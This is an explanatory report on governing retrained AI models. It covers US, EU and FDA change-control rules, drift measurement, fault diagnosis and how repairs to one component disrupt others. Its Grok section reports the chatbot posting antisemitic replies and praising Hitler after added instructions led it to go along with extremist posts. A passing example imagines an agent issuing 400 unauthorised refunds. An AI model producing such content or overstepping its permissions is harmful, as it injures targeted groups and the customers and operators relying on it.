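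The OCC's supervisory framework creates no new duties, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence* (2026) points to the framework's permissive wording, which describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Banks will probably still read the framework closely because examiners can use it.

The two documents divide systems by technology, but a single decision may involve both kinds. For example, an agent might release a held payment whenever a fraud model's score is below 0.3. The fraud model falls under the April guidance and the agent under the November framework, which counts releasing fraud holds among the higher-consequence uses, according to National Law Review. If the scores drift downwards, the agent will release payments it should have held. A bank that keeps separate inventories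 and grades for the two kinds of system could easily miss this, so it makes sense to use one inventory and one set of grades for both.

### Changes to a medical device without a new review

If every retrained version of a model needed full approval, a bank or hospital might keep using a worse model to avoid the paperwork. But the original approval would soon mean little if the model could be retrained without limit, because the model in use could be very different from the one approved.

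The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, handles this with a *predetermined change control plan*. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device, and FDA reviews the two together. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission each time. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains the three parts a plan should contain, which stayed the same when FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025.

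The *description of modifications* lists each planned change, the reason for it, and the expected frequency of updates. It also states whether software or people will carry out the changes and whether every device will get the same ones. FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Retraining on new data from the same patient population and the same type of signal can qualify, as can support for another make of camera, but a change to the device's intended use can't.

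The *modification protocol* sets out the method, in four parts.

1. *Data management* covers how the manufacturer will collect new data and keep the test data separate from the training data.
2. *Retraining practices* identify which parts of the system may change and what triggers retraining, such as a certain quantity of new data or observed drift.
3. *Performance evaluation* fixes the tests and the acceptance criteria in advance. If a new version fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it records the result and does not release the change.
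4. *Update procedures* cover how the manufacturer will install the change, inform users and monitor the results. They may include criteria for returning to an earlier version.

The evaluation compares each new version with both the last version and the original device. Comparing only with the last version would let small losses add up. Suppose a device detects 95% of emergencies, and each update is allowed to lose up to one percentage point. Five updates could each lose 0.8 points and pass, leaving the device at 91%. A comparison with the original would stop the second update, because detection would already be down 1.6 points.

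The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits of each change against its risks, including harm to patients and unintended bias, and explains how the tests in the protocol control those risks. It also covers how the changes affect one another, their cumulative effect, and their effect on the device's other software and hardware.

Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff capture usable ultrasound images of the heart, is one device with a change control plan. FDA authorised it in February 2020, and the agency's AI action plan of January 2021 highlighted the manufacturer's use of such a plan for future modifications. Some of FDA's product codes, its categories of device, now explicitly include a plan. *PCCPs*, a guide by the consultancy Innolitics, gives QVD as an example.

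One invented example in FDA's guidance is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that the software's ability to detect real emergencies stays within a fixed margin of the original's. One retrained version meets both conditions, so the manufacturer updates the label, tells users and releases it. Another version can also predict instability before it begins, but the plan includes no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise this ability.

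FDA staff stressed in a webinar, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), that the plans are "fully optional". A manufacturer without one can submit each significant change separately. However, a manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling an unlawful device, and FDA can respond with measures including seizure.

### The EU rules and the security RMF

The EU's AI Act similarly requires a provider to complete a *conformity assessment* before selling a high-risk AI system. This is a documented check against requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, the provider carries out the check itself. A CV screener would need this assessment, but the bank's fraud model probably would not, because the Act's entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

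Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial under Article 43(4) if the provider specified them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation at the time of the initial assessment.

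It isn't entirely clear whether a model that staff retrain offline every month "continues to learn" in this sense. This may not matter much, because the definition of a substantial modification already excludes changes planned in the initial assessment. A customer has more reason to be careful, because an employer that buys a CV screener and retrains it on its own hiring records could be making a substantial modification, which would give it the duties of a provider.

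These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law.

The security RMF has no equivalent list of changes that the official approves in advance. SP 800-37 provides for a new authorisation decision after a significant change, meaning one likely to substantively affect the system's security or privacy. A new operating system or a new type of information could qualify. The organisation can limit the reassessment to the controls that the change affects. If the organisation monitors its controls continuously, the official can also review the risk as evidence arrives instead of waiting for a fixed renewal date.

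### May a model be retrained every month without asking again?

All these regimes can allow monthly retraining, but they differ in what the organisation must do first and in who would make any new decision. Under the US bank guidance, which is included in the table, the bank makes its own decision. None of the documents discusses monthly retraining separately, so the table's answers are based on their general rules.

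| Regime | Monthly retraining without a new decision? | What would require a new decision | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance (SR 26-2) | Yes, if the bank's own policy allows it | Whatever the bank's policy specifies; the scope and frequency of changes affect how often it validates the model | The bank's validators |
| FDA change control plan | Yes, if the plan covers it and each version passes the agreed tests | A significant change outside the plan, or a departure from its method | FDA |
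| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, if the initial assessment planned for it | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the purpose | Usually the provider; an outside body in some cases |
| NIST security RMF | Usually, if the data, software and access stay much the same | A significant change to security or privacy | The organisation's authorising official |

Approval to retrain a live model is easiest to get under the security RMF, but that approval is also the least informative about the model. Retraining through the same pipeline on the same kinds of data would rarely change a system's security much, so the authorisation could remain in force while the model became steadily less accurate. An FDA plan takes much more work, but it requires evidence that each new version performs well enough. Although banks aren't subject to the FDA's rules, a bank could write a plan with the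 same three parts and have its own validators approve it.

### Can anyone plan for changes they cannot foresee?

An obvious objection to all such plans is that nobody can list future changes in advance. The bank can't predict what methods criminals will use next year, so it can't say today what its model will need to learn. The FDA's preference for a few specific changes seems to make this worse, because the most urgent repairs may be ones nobody thought of.

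A retraining plan sets limits on the method and the acceptable result, so it does not have to predict what the model will learn. For example, a bank could commit to retraining its fraud model on confirmed payments from the previous twelve months, with the same inputs, and to releasing a new version only if it catches at least as much fraud as the original without blocking more honest customers. That plan would cover many kinds of fraud that do not exist yet.

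This works well for drift, but less well when the repair requires a different method. In another of FDA's invented examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan lists this change, but the manufacturer has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new submission. The bank would be in a similar position if it could catch a new type of fraud only by adding data about customers' phones. A new review seems right in both cases because nobody has examined the new method, but an organisation may not have time for one during a fault.

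The limits on the result also catch only the problems that the tests measure. A retrained fraud model might pass every test and still cause errors in downstream components that were set up for the old scores. It is easy to leave these errors out of the acceptance criteria because they appear in components that the bank did not change. The dependency map shows which components to include in the tests.

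The bank can decide beforehand what a shortened approval for urgent repairs would involve. The Federal Reserve guidance allows for cases where a bank sometimes has to use a model before it has finished validating it. In those cases, it should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider extra controls, such as restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. For example, the bank could use the new version on 5% of payments for the first two days, with the named person ready to switch it off.

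## Detecting a fault and finding its cause

Before the bank's named person can decide to stop the fraud model, someone has to notice that it is failing. Someone also has to find out why, because different causes can produce the same symptom. If the model catches 80% of frauds in October after catching 90% all summer, criminals may have changed their methods, or a supplier may have sent the wrong merchant categories. Retraining would probably help if criminals had changed their methods, but if the categories were wrong, it would fit the model to bad data.

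### What the bank can watch

The bank can monitor the model's inputs and outputs, the actions that follow, complaints, and outcomes. Inputs (such as amounts, merchants and the share of missing values) and outputs (such as scores and the share of payments blocked) are available within seconds. They can show that something has changed, but rarely whether the change matters.

Actions are what people and programs do with the outputs, such as blocking a card. Actions matter most for agents, because an agent can send a customer a polite, accurate reply while issuing 400 unauthorised refunds. Complaints arrive within hours or days, but they are a skewed sample, because a customer whose card stops working in a shop phones at once, while one who has lost $5 may never notice.

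The best evidence is the outcome, meaning whether a payment was fraudulent, but it often arrives too late. Customers may not spot a false payment until they read their monthly statement, and the bank then has to investigate. Suppose criminals make 200 fraudulent payments in a week and the model catches 160 of them, or 80%. The bank confirms those within a day by phoning the customers. By the end of the week, customers have reported only 10 of the 40 frauds that the model missed, so the dashboard shows a catch rate of 160 out of 170, or 94%. If the bank's alarm is set to go off below 87%, it won't go off, even though the true rate is 80%.

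The bank can reduce this problem by comparing each week's figure with those of earlier weeks at the same age. In a normal week, the model catches 180 of 200 frauds, and customers report 5 of the other 20 by the end of the week. The model has then caught 97% of the known frauds (180 of 185), so a figure of 94% at the same point is a warning. This works only if customers report fraud at a steady pace. It also doesn't help with blocked payments, because the bank may never learn whether they were fraudulent.

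Late outcomes are a common complaint. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, draws on a review of 87 papers and the views of practitioners at three workshops in 2025, which were attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It covers six kinds of monitoring: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The bank's concern is functionality, where the difficulties included missing or delayed outcomes, drift, and the lack of an agreed baseline for normal performance. One participant said it was unclear what the plan was after someone found an anomaly.

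The report catalogues difficulties and concentrates on generative AI. It is good evidence of what practitioners find hard, but it does not measure how often monitoring fails or test which methods work.

Investigators also need to follow a single payment through the data feed, the model and the programs that act on its score. Rao and colleagues found that logs are often scattered across parts of a system. Using the same payment number in every log would help. According to MeriTalk, NIST may extend its log-management guide, SP 800-92, to cover AI models, but participants in NIST's workshop on AI incidents pointed out that logging can conflict with privacy. The prompts, outputs and tool records that investigators want may contain sensitive information, so the bank has to decide in advance what to keep, for how long, and who may read it.

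### Measuring drift

Drift takes two forms. In an *input shift*, the distribution of the payment details *x* changes, but the probability of the correct answer *y* ("fraud" or "genuine") for a given *x* does not. In a *shift in the input-output relation*, often called concept drift, that probability changes, as it did for small streaming payments. The bank can detect an input shift from the inputs alone, but to confirm a change in the relation it needs to know which payments were fraudulent.

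A common measure of input shift is the *population stability index* (PSI). The bank divides the payments into groups, called bins, and compares each bin's share of payments now, *p*, with its share in a reference period, *q*. It then adds up one term for each bin:

PSI = Σ (*p* − *q*) · ln(*p*/*q*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose half the payments were online and half in shops during the reference period, and now 70% are online and 30% in shops. The online bin contributes (0.7 − 0.5) · ln(0.7/0.5), which is about 0.067. The shop bin contributes (0.3 − 0.5) · ln(0.3/0.5), which is about 0.102. The PSI is the sum, about 0.17. If nothing had changed, it would be zero. No term can be negative, because both factors are negative when *p* is smaller than *q*.

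A common rule of thumb in credit scoring treats a PSI below 0.1 as minor and one above 0.25 as large, so 0.17 would be worth investigating. But the rule doesn't account for sample size. With ten equal bins and only 100 payments in each period, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18. With 10,000 payments in each period, the average falls to about 0.002. PSI also can't be calculated when a bin is empty, so analysts usually merge that bin with a neighbouring one.

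A high PSI does not prove that the model is performing worse. Online shopping, for example, rises before Christmas every year, but if the model is equally accurate for online and shop payments, this shift does not change its overall accuracy.

A low PSI does not prove that the model is safe either. Suppose fraud makes up 0.2% of payments and all of it moves from shops to websites, while honest customers behave as before. A 50/50 split becomes 50.2% online and 49.8% in shops, and the PSI is only about 0.000016, even though the model might now miss most of the fraud. The bank could add more bins or also calculate the PSI of the model's scores, but fraud is so rare that a shift in it would still be hard to see. A PSI alarm is a reason to investigate, but the bank needs confirmed cases to know whether the model has become worse.

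### Working through the possible causes

After an alarm, a team should check whether the model is at fault before deciding how to retrain it. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a textbook chapter on AI systems that handle personal data, rightly warns that monitoring is useless without a plan for reacting, but it advises teams to go straight from detecting drift or a sudden drop in performance to deciding how to retrain. It recommends version records mainly so that the team can trace or reverse changes made by automatic retraining. The same records are just as useful for checking whether the model is at fault in the first place.

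A practical order of diagnosis starts with the cheapest checks, which also rule out faults that could spoil the later ones.

1. *Measuring error.* The figure may be wrong and the model fine. Perhaps the disputes team has begun to count customers who regret a purchase as victims of fraud. Staff recalculate the detection rate from the raw records for both periods, with the same definitions and the same waiting time. If the fall disappears, they correct the measurement and leave the model alone.

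2. *Broken data feed.* If the fall is real, staff compare what the model received with the original payment records, looking for missing values, old data and wrong units. They then score the affected payments again with the correct data. If the results return to normal, the bank repairs the feed and keeps the bad records out of future training data.

3. *Changed configuration or instructions.* If the inputs are correct, staff compare the code, settings and any written instructions with the last approved version. They run the same cases through the old setup while keeping the model the same. If the old setup works, they undo the changes one at a time until they find the cause, and then reverse it.

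4. *Changed supplier model.* A supplier can replace a rented model while the bank changes nothing. To check, the bank sends it a fixed set of test cases and compares the answers with earlier ones. A generative model may answer the same question differently each time, so staff have to repeat each case. If the chatbot gave the wrong refund deadline in 2 of 100 runs last month and does so in 30 now, the supplier has probably changed something. The bank can return to the earlier version, if the supplier still offers it, or restrict or suspend the service. A similar comparison can reveal a fault in the bank's own latest retraining.

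5. *Attack.* If the fixed cases give the same results as before, staff look at who is behind the new errors. Missed frauds that come from a few devices, or that follow a burst of small test payments, suggest an attacker. Staff also check whether anyone has altered the fraud labels. Signs of an attack call for the security team, which can block accounts and preserve evidence. Retraining should wait until the bank trusts its data.

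6. *Drift.* Errors spread across many unrelated customers are more likely to come from drift. Staff test the model on last year's confirmed cases and on recent ones. If it still does well on the old cases and badly on the new ones, they train a trial version on recent data and test it on later payments. If the trial version does better, retraining is the right response.

7. *Flaw in the model itself.* If the model also fails on the same kind of payment in the old data, the weakness was there from the start. It may have been too rare to notice, or the original tests may have ignored it. Retraining with the same method would probably reproduce a badly chosen objective, so the bank needs a redesign, with a patch or a fallback in the meantime.

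The last two causes can overlap. A model that was always poor at foreign payments will do more damage when customers start to travel, and the bank could describe this as drift or as an old flaw. Either way, if the trial version does better on foreign payments, more recent data may be enough.

The timing of a fault can help identify its cause. A sudden drop in performance at 11 p.m. on a Monday is more likely to come from a changed file or setting than from a million customers changing their habits at once. Drift is often slower, although a new fraud technique can spread in days. There may be more than one cause, so staff should measure again after each repair before declaring the problem solved.

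If losses are mounting, the bank can switch to the fallback at once and look for the cause afterwards. Clear signs of a break-in are a reason to start with the fifth check. Staff should save the logs, settings and model version before they change anything, because a restart can destroy the evidence.

### Grok, July 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that answers posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it began posting antisemitic replies, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". People who saw those replies could easily have concluded that xAI had trained the model on hateful material and needed to retrain it.

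xAI gave a different explanation. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of the company's statement. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the chatbot added a set of outdated instructions to what the model received. Staff noticed the bad replies the next morning. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

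To find the cause, the staff ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. They traced the behaviour to three instructions. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending politically correct people, another to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to go along with extremist posts in a thread when it should have refused. The company removed the outdated code, reorganised the system and published the new instructions.

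The statement, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". This is the third cause in the order of diagnosis above, a change of instructions. Retraining would not have removed it, because the upstream code would have sent the new model the same instructions. Training might have made the model better at resisting them, but that would have taken longer than deleting them.

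Two days after the incident, before xAI published its findings, Czopek (2025) suggested a broader cause in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. She pointed to a change over the 4 July weekend in Grok's public instructions, which now told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. She also thought that Grok's training and the material it gathers had probably played a part.

xAI's account has more detail and rests on experiments, but the company was investigating itself and had a commercial reason to clear its model. The experiments also answer a narrower question than whether the model was at fault. If removing an instruction stops the behaviour, the instruction was necessary for it in that model, but another model might have received the same three lines and still refused to praise Hitler. To test this, xAI could have given identical instructions and posts to several models.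 If only Grok had misbehaved, its training would have been part of the cause, even though removing the instructions was still the right first repair.

The incident also shows the value of recording the complete text a model receives. Staff who checked only the published instructions could have missed lines that a program added later.

### Can software find the cause?

Much recent research aims to detect faults sooner. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, review several methods, including one by Zhang and colleagues for outcomes that arrive late. It combines a few confirmed labels with many artificial ones to calculate a lower limit for the model's error rate, with a statistical guarantee on the rate of false alarms. If even the lower limit is too high, the bank has good reason to act. Banerjee and Raju point out that such monitors can detect that risk has crossed a threshold but do not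 estimate which component is responsible.

CENTRY, a proposed method, is meant to both detect a fault and find its cause. It treats the monitored system as a black box and works from its inputs and outputs. It predicts what the system will do next, measures how surprising the actual behaviour is, and estimates separate risks for the data, the hardware and the model. It then chooses an intervention, such as disabling a data source, and updates its predictions.

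Banerjee and Raju illustrate this with an invented assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. Asked about taking two drugs together, the assistant replies that no special review or monitoring is needed. CENTRY had assigned a probability of only 4% to a confident answer without sources. It measures surprise as the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which here is 3.219, above the alarm level of 2.5. The alarm means only that the answer is unusual, and the answer may still be correct.

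CENTRY then gives the data a risk rating of 0.977, the hardware 0.011 and the model 0.036. In this example, each rating is the estimated probability that a hidden risk variable for that component is above zero. The ratings need not add up to one, because more than one component can be at fault. Only the data rating exceeds its limit of 0.3. CENTRY therefore disables a poorly documented source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give a confident answer. It predicts that the data rating will then fall to about 0.02.

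Banerjee and Raju chose the probabilities and the estimates behind the ratings themselves, so the example shows how the arithmetic works, but not whether CENTRY can find a real fault. They acknowledge that they have not yet validated the method experimentally. They prove mathematical guarantees, but under strong assumptions. For instance, the limit on how long CENTRY takes to detect a lasting change assumes that the monitor is given the size of the change from the moment it begins, which in practice is much of what the bank is trying to find out.

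Attribution is also difficult in principle, because the same bad answer can come from poor data, a weak model, or the two together when neither would have caused it alone. Banerjee and Raju accept that behaviour alone may not identify a unique cause. CENTRY has no separate category for interactions between components, and its basic version has none for instructions, although users can add components. The basic version would presumably have attributed Grok's fault to the model, which xAI said was not responsible, and an engineer who trusted that rating might have started retraining.

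CENTRY can learn which behaviour goes with which cause from a database of past cases supported by evidence such as audits, incident investigations and experiments that change one component at a time. People would have to diagnose many faults by hand before the software could recognise similar ones. A new case should be added to the database as an example only after further evidence supports the explanation, so that CENTRY does not learn from its own unconfirmed diagnoses.

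Banerjee and Raju also propose a way to test the method, which a bank could use on any fault-locating tool. Staff deliberately damage one component of a test system, for example by supplying old merchant categories, and check whether the rating for data rises while the others stay fairly steady. They then repeat the test, once with less computing power and once with a weaker model. The bank should also test a changed instruction and a case with two faults at once.

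## How repairing one component can damage another

Correctly diagnosing and repairing a fault can still leave the bank worse off, because other components may have adapted to it. Suppose one model estimates a customer's normal monthly spending, and a second model uses the estimate to set a card limit. For a customer who spends $100, the first model estimates $110. These estimates have run high in past data, so the second model has learned to multiply them by 0.909, which gives almost exactly $100. If an engineer then removes the bias from the first model, the second model still multiplies by 0.909, and the final figure falls to about $91.

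Testing the first model alone would show a clear improvement. The damage appears only in tests that run the two models together, in every combination that might run.

| First model | Second model | Final figure (truth: $100) |
|---|---|---|
| Old, reads $110 | Old, multiplies by 0.909 | $100 |
| Repaired, reads $100 | Old, multiplies by 0.909 | $91 |
| Repaired, reads $100 | Retrained, multiplies by 1 | $100 |
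| Old, reads $110 | Retrained, multiplies by 1 | $110 |

Whichever model the bank changes first, the figures will be wrong until it changes the other. The bank has to either switch both at once or supply the old and new estimates side by side during the changeover. The last row also shows how a rollback can make a failure worse if the bank restores the old version of the first model but forgets to restore the second.

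### Entanglement, correction cascades and undeclared users

Drawing on their experience at Google, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) warned in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that a model probably fits itself to the errors in a badly calibrated input, so correcting that input without notice will disrupt the model. The paper reports no measurements, but engineers still use its terms for the ways components come to depend on each other.

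*Entanglement* means that a model uses its inputs in combination, so a change to one alters the best use of the others. Sculley and colleagues summed this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". It also affects groups of models that vote. Suppose a bank has three fraud models vote on 100 payments, and each is wrong about 10 of them, but never the same ones. At least two models are right about every payment, so the majority is always right. The bank then replaces model A with a better one that makes only 5 mistakes, all on payments that model B also gets wrong. The majority is now wrong about those 5, so the system's accuracy falls from 100% to 95%. Retraining the program that combines the votes may not help, because its input can be the same, with A and B outvoting C, whether C is wrong or A and B are.

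A *correction cascade* starts when a team adjusts an existing model's output as a shortcut to solving a new problem. Suppose the bank has a fraud model for card payments and wants one for transfers, so a team trains a small model to adjust the card score. Another team then adjusts that result for business customers. Any improvement to the card model now disrupts both adjustments, and the bank may reach a point where it can't improve any single component without making the whole system worse. Sculley and colleagues suggested giving the original model enough information to distinguish the cases, or accepting the extra work of separate models.

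*Undeclared users are* people or programs that use an output without its owner's knowledge. For example, the marketing department might read fraud scores from a log file to decide who gets a special offer. The dependency map would not show this, and the fraud team would learn of it only after a repair changed who got the offers. Restricting access helps, because engineers with a deadline tend to use whatever signal is easiest to get.

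### Early experiments on captions, cars and people

The first experiments to measure these effects used systems that are now old, but the experimental designs are still useful. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studied a program that wrote captions for photographs. A detector listed words for the contents of the picture, a language model generated 500 possible captions from those words alone, and a ranker chose one. To find out which component was most worth improving, the researchers paid online workers to correct each component's output. They then fed the corrections back into the system and had workers judge the resulting captions.

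On 1,000 images, 57.8% of the original captions were satisfactory. Correcting the detector's words raised this to 68.0%, correcting the language model's sentences to 59.3%, and correcting the ranker's choice to 73.6%. All the corrections together raised it to 86.9%. The designers had assumed that the detector was a better component to improve than the ranker, so this exercise, which cost $1,850 for the full set of corrections, could have kept them from working on the wrong one.

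Some corrections made captions worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed "computer". Workers corrected the list, but the language model rated a bear in glasses as unlikely and produced a caption about a person. Across all the images, correcting only the detector's words for activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions to 57.1%, though the drop was small enough that it could be chance. Retraining the later components on the corrected words might have prevented some of the damage, but the researchers did not do this.

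In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) retrained the models that relied on the improved one. Their system, of a kind a self-driving car might use, had one model that estimated depth from a pair of cameras and others that used those estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. A new version of the depth model reduced the average error from 1.28 to 1.21 on the researchers' chosen measure. The researchers then trained two detector designs on its output and scored them out of 100.

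With the new depth model, car detection fell by about a point in both designs, from 39.9 to 38.8 and from 33.6 to 32.8. Pedestrian detection fell from 34.4 to 27.6 in one design and hardly changed in the other. Car detection probably fell because the new model, though more accurate within 20 metres, was less accurate beyond that, where most of the cars were. The pedestrian test counted only people within 20 metres, where the depth information had improved. But the detectors had also trained on distant people, whose shapes were now noisier, and this seems to have interfered with what they learned about nearby people.

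When Wu and colleagues trained the pedestrian detectors on nearby people only, the new depth model gave better results than the old one with both designs (34.2 against 30.5 for the first, and 46.1 against 44.1 for the second). But the first design's 34.2 was still no better than the original system's 34.4 before the upgrade.

Whether retraining downstream will work depends on where the new error comes from. Wu and colleagues split the downstream model's error, above the lowest achievable, into three terms:

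excess error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

*Upstream error* comes from losing information that the upstream model used to supply, as with the distant cars. Retraining the detector can't restore that information. *Approximation error* arises when the downstream model is too simple to use the new output, for instance if it can only draw a straight line between two groups that can now be separated only by a curve. A more flexible model might help. *Estimation error* comes from training on too few examples or with an imperfect method, so more data may reduce it. If a bank repairs its fraud model and retrains its case-ranking model, but performance doesn't recover, it should check whether the new fraud scores lack information that the old ones contained.

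A repair can also disrupt the work of investigators who have learned which alerts to ignore. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, used an online game to test how updates affect people who have learned when an AI is wrong. Players decided whether boxes were defective, with advice from an AI assistant that was right 80% of the time. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also reject the advice and have the answer worked out for them, with no gain or loss. Accepting all the advice earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so players made money only by learning when the assistant was wrong, for example about blue squares.

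Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers switched to an assistant that was right 85% of the time. Players did better if the new one made no new kinds of mistake, but if it made mistakes where the old one had been reliable, they did worse than they would have with the old one, because they had to relearn when to trust the assistant. The boxes were artificial and nobody could become an expert in them, so the size of the effect in a real office is uncertain.

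Bansal and colleagues also proposed a *compatibility score*, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. Suppose the bank's old model is right on 9,000 of 10,000 test payments, and the new one corrects 700 of the old errors but makes 400 new ones. The new model is right on 300 more payments overall, but its compatibility is 8,600 out of 9,000, or about 96%. In tests on predicting reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk, models trained on 5,000 examples were more accurate than models trained on 200, but compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. Monthly retraining would normally change the data much less.

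Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty for new errors during training:

total loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × penalty for errors on cases the old model got right

A larger *λ* makes the new model more compatible, but eventually less accurate. Bansal and colleagues found that developers could often gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy. A follow-up paper, *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), suggests penalizing errors more heavily on the kinds of cases a particular user usually handles.

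### Retrieval systems and agents

Many current systems contain several language models, or combine one with search tools. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a search component finds relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. The bank's chatbot might use RAG to look up the refund policy.

*Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation* (2025) reports a case similar to the one Wu and colleagues studied. On two datasets, one training method produced a better retriever than standard RAG training, but worse answers. A different method of training the retriever and the answering model together improved both retrieval and answers. A bank that rents its answering model from a supplier may be unable to train the two together.

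More often, improvements lose part of their value when combined. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, tested 450 configurations of RAG systems. Based on their separate results, the three best retrieval techniques should have raised retrieval quality by 47% together, but a system that used all three gained only 17%. The techniques seem to have made some of the same improvements. Gains in *faithfulness*, which is how well an answer reflects the retrieved documents, added up roughly as expected. Levy and colleagues also found that tuning a system for either retrieval or faithfulness could worsen the other, and that the best design for a small collection fell 13.7% behind at 200,000 documents. They scored faithfulness with a language model, and the exact scores depended on which model they used, so their rankings are more reliable than their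 individual figures.

Adding components to an agent can make it perform worse. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) describes tests of an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, that answered questions requiring several facts. The agent averaged 0.233 on a scale from 0 to 1 with tool use alone, but 0.177 with every optional component switched on, and it did worse with all of them in eight of ten repeated trials. A larger model might cope better with the additions, so the result is a reason to test combinations of components, but it doesn't show that complicated agents are worse in general.

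Testing components one at a time can also make useful ones look useless. In *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026), a multi-agent system operating Android phones completed about 79% of its test tasks. Dividing the work among agents mattered a great deal, while removing any other single mechanism made no significant difference. Yet in a version without that division of work, the other mechanisms together added about 12 percentage points to the completion rate. If the bank removed a check because a test showed no effect, it might later find that a second check had been catching the same errors.

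Errors can also grow as they pass between agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) explains that an agent typically accepts a faulty input from another agent as true and builds on it, where a human colleague might question it. *IF-MAP* (2026) adds that improving the agent responsible for a failure does not necessarily help most. Its method makes small changes to one agent's instructions at a time and measures the effect on the final result. The captioning study found much the same a decade earlier, when improving ranking helped more than improving detection.

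### When a supplier changes the model

A bank that rents a language model may have to replace it even if it is working well. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a company with more than a dozen products built on such models, which has had to move them to new models about once a year. The written instructions, or prompt, make this harder because staff have adapted them to the old model. Suppose the bank's chatbot used to give long answers, so someone added "be very brief" to the prompt. A new model that is already concise might then omit the refund deadline. Like the 0.909 multiplier, the added instruction corrects for a component that has since changed. Testing the new model with the old prompt would therefore make the model look worse than it is.

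In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) examined how open-source projects coped when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google retired models. He estimated from code changes on GitHub that 82% of the moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date. This is not the share of applications that broke, because some were not in active use and others had perhaps stopped using the model earlier. Human coders checked late changes and classed 40% of the confirmed migrations as repairs to a live service.

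Replacing a model took more work when the application had more components attached to it. A typical application that only sent prompts needed 6 new lines of code, one with retrieval needed 155, and one with a fine-tuned model needed 693, because the fine-tuning had to be redone on a new base model. Some replacements rejected settings that the old model had accepted. About 8% of the confirmed migrations involved silent failures, in which the surrounding program hid the error. One application that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Only 4.5% of the messages describing the changes mentioned evaluation or regression tests. Developers may run tests without mentioning them, but Kim concluded that most projects changed models without measuring the effect.

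The software company Tursio describes a more careful approach in *Prompt Migration* (2025). Its staff run a set of test tasks on the new model, rewrite the prompts for those that fail, and repeat until all pass. They then run the customers' existing workload, add any tasks that fail to the test set, and start again. The company reports that this cut the time for a migration from a couple of months to a couple of weeks. However, Tursio is assessing its own product, and part of the time saved may have come from practice.

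### Testing and releasing a repair

The bank should judge a repair by both the repaired component's score and the final result, such as money lost to fraud and honest customers blocked. It can run the same stored payments through the old and new versions of the whole chain and examine every case where the outcome changes. Because averages can hide problems, it should also count new errors and compare groups such as foreign payments, new merchants and large amounts separately. The investigators should work with the new scores in a trial before the release, because they will need time to adjust.

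The order of updates matters too. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) represents a system as a graph without loops, in which arrows show where each model's output goes. In such a graph, the bank can follow the arrows, repairing and checking each upstream model before retraining the models that depend on it. It should release nothing until the whole chain passes. If the scores affect the next round of training data, as happens when payments are blocked, the real system has a loop, and the bank needs to check the chain again after the next retraining.

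Releasing several repairs together makes it harder to tell which one caused a problem. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a detector of faked medical images that repeatedly revised its own instructions. In one round it accepted seven changes, each of which had looked safe alone. Together they left it recognising 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes, and ten more rounds of revision did not restore the balance between the two kinds of error. It is therefore best to release unrelated repairs separately. Repairs that depend on each other, like those to the two spending models, have to be released together, and the bank should test them as a single change.

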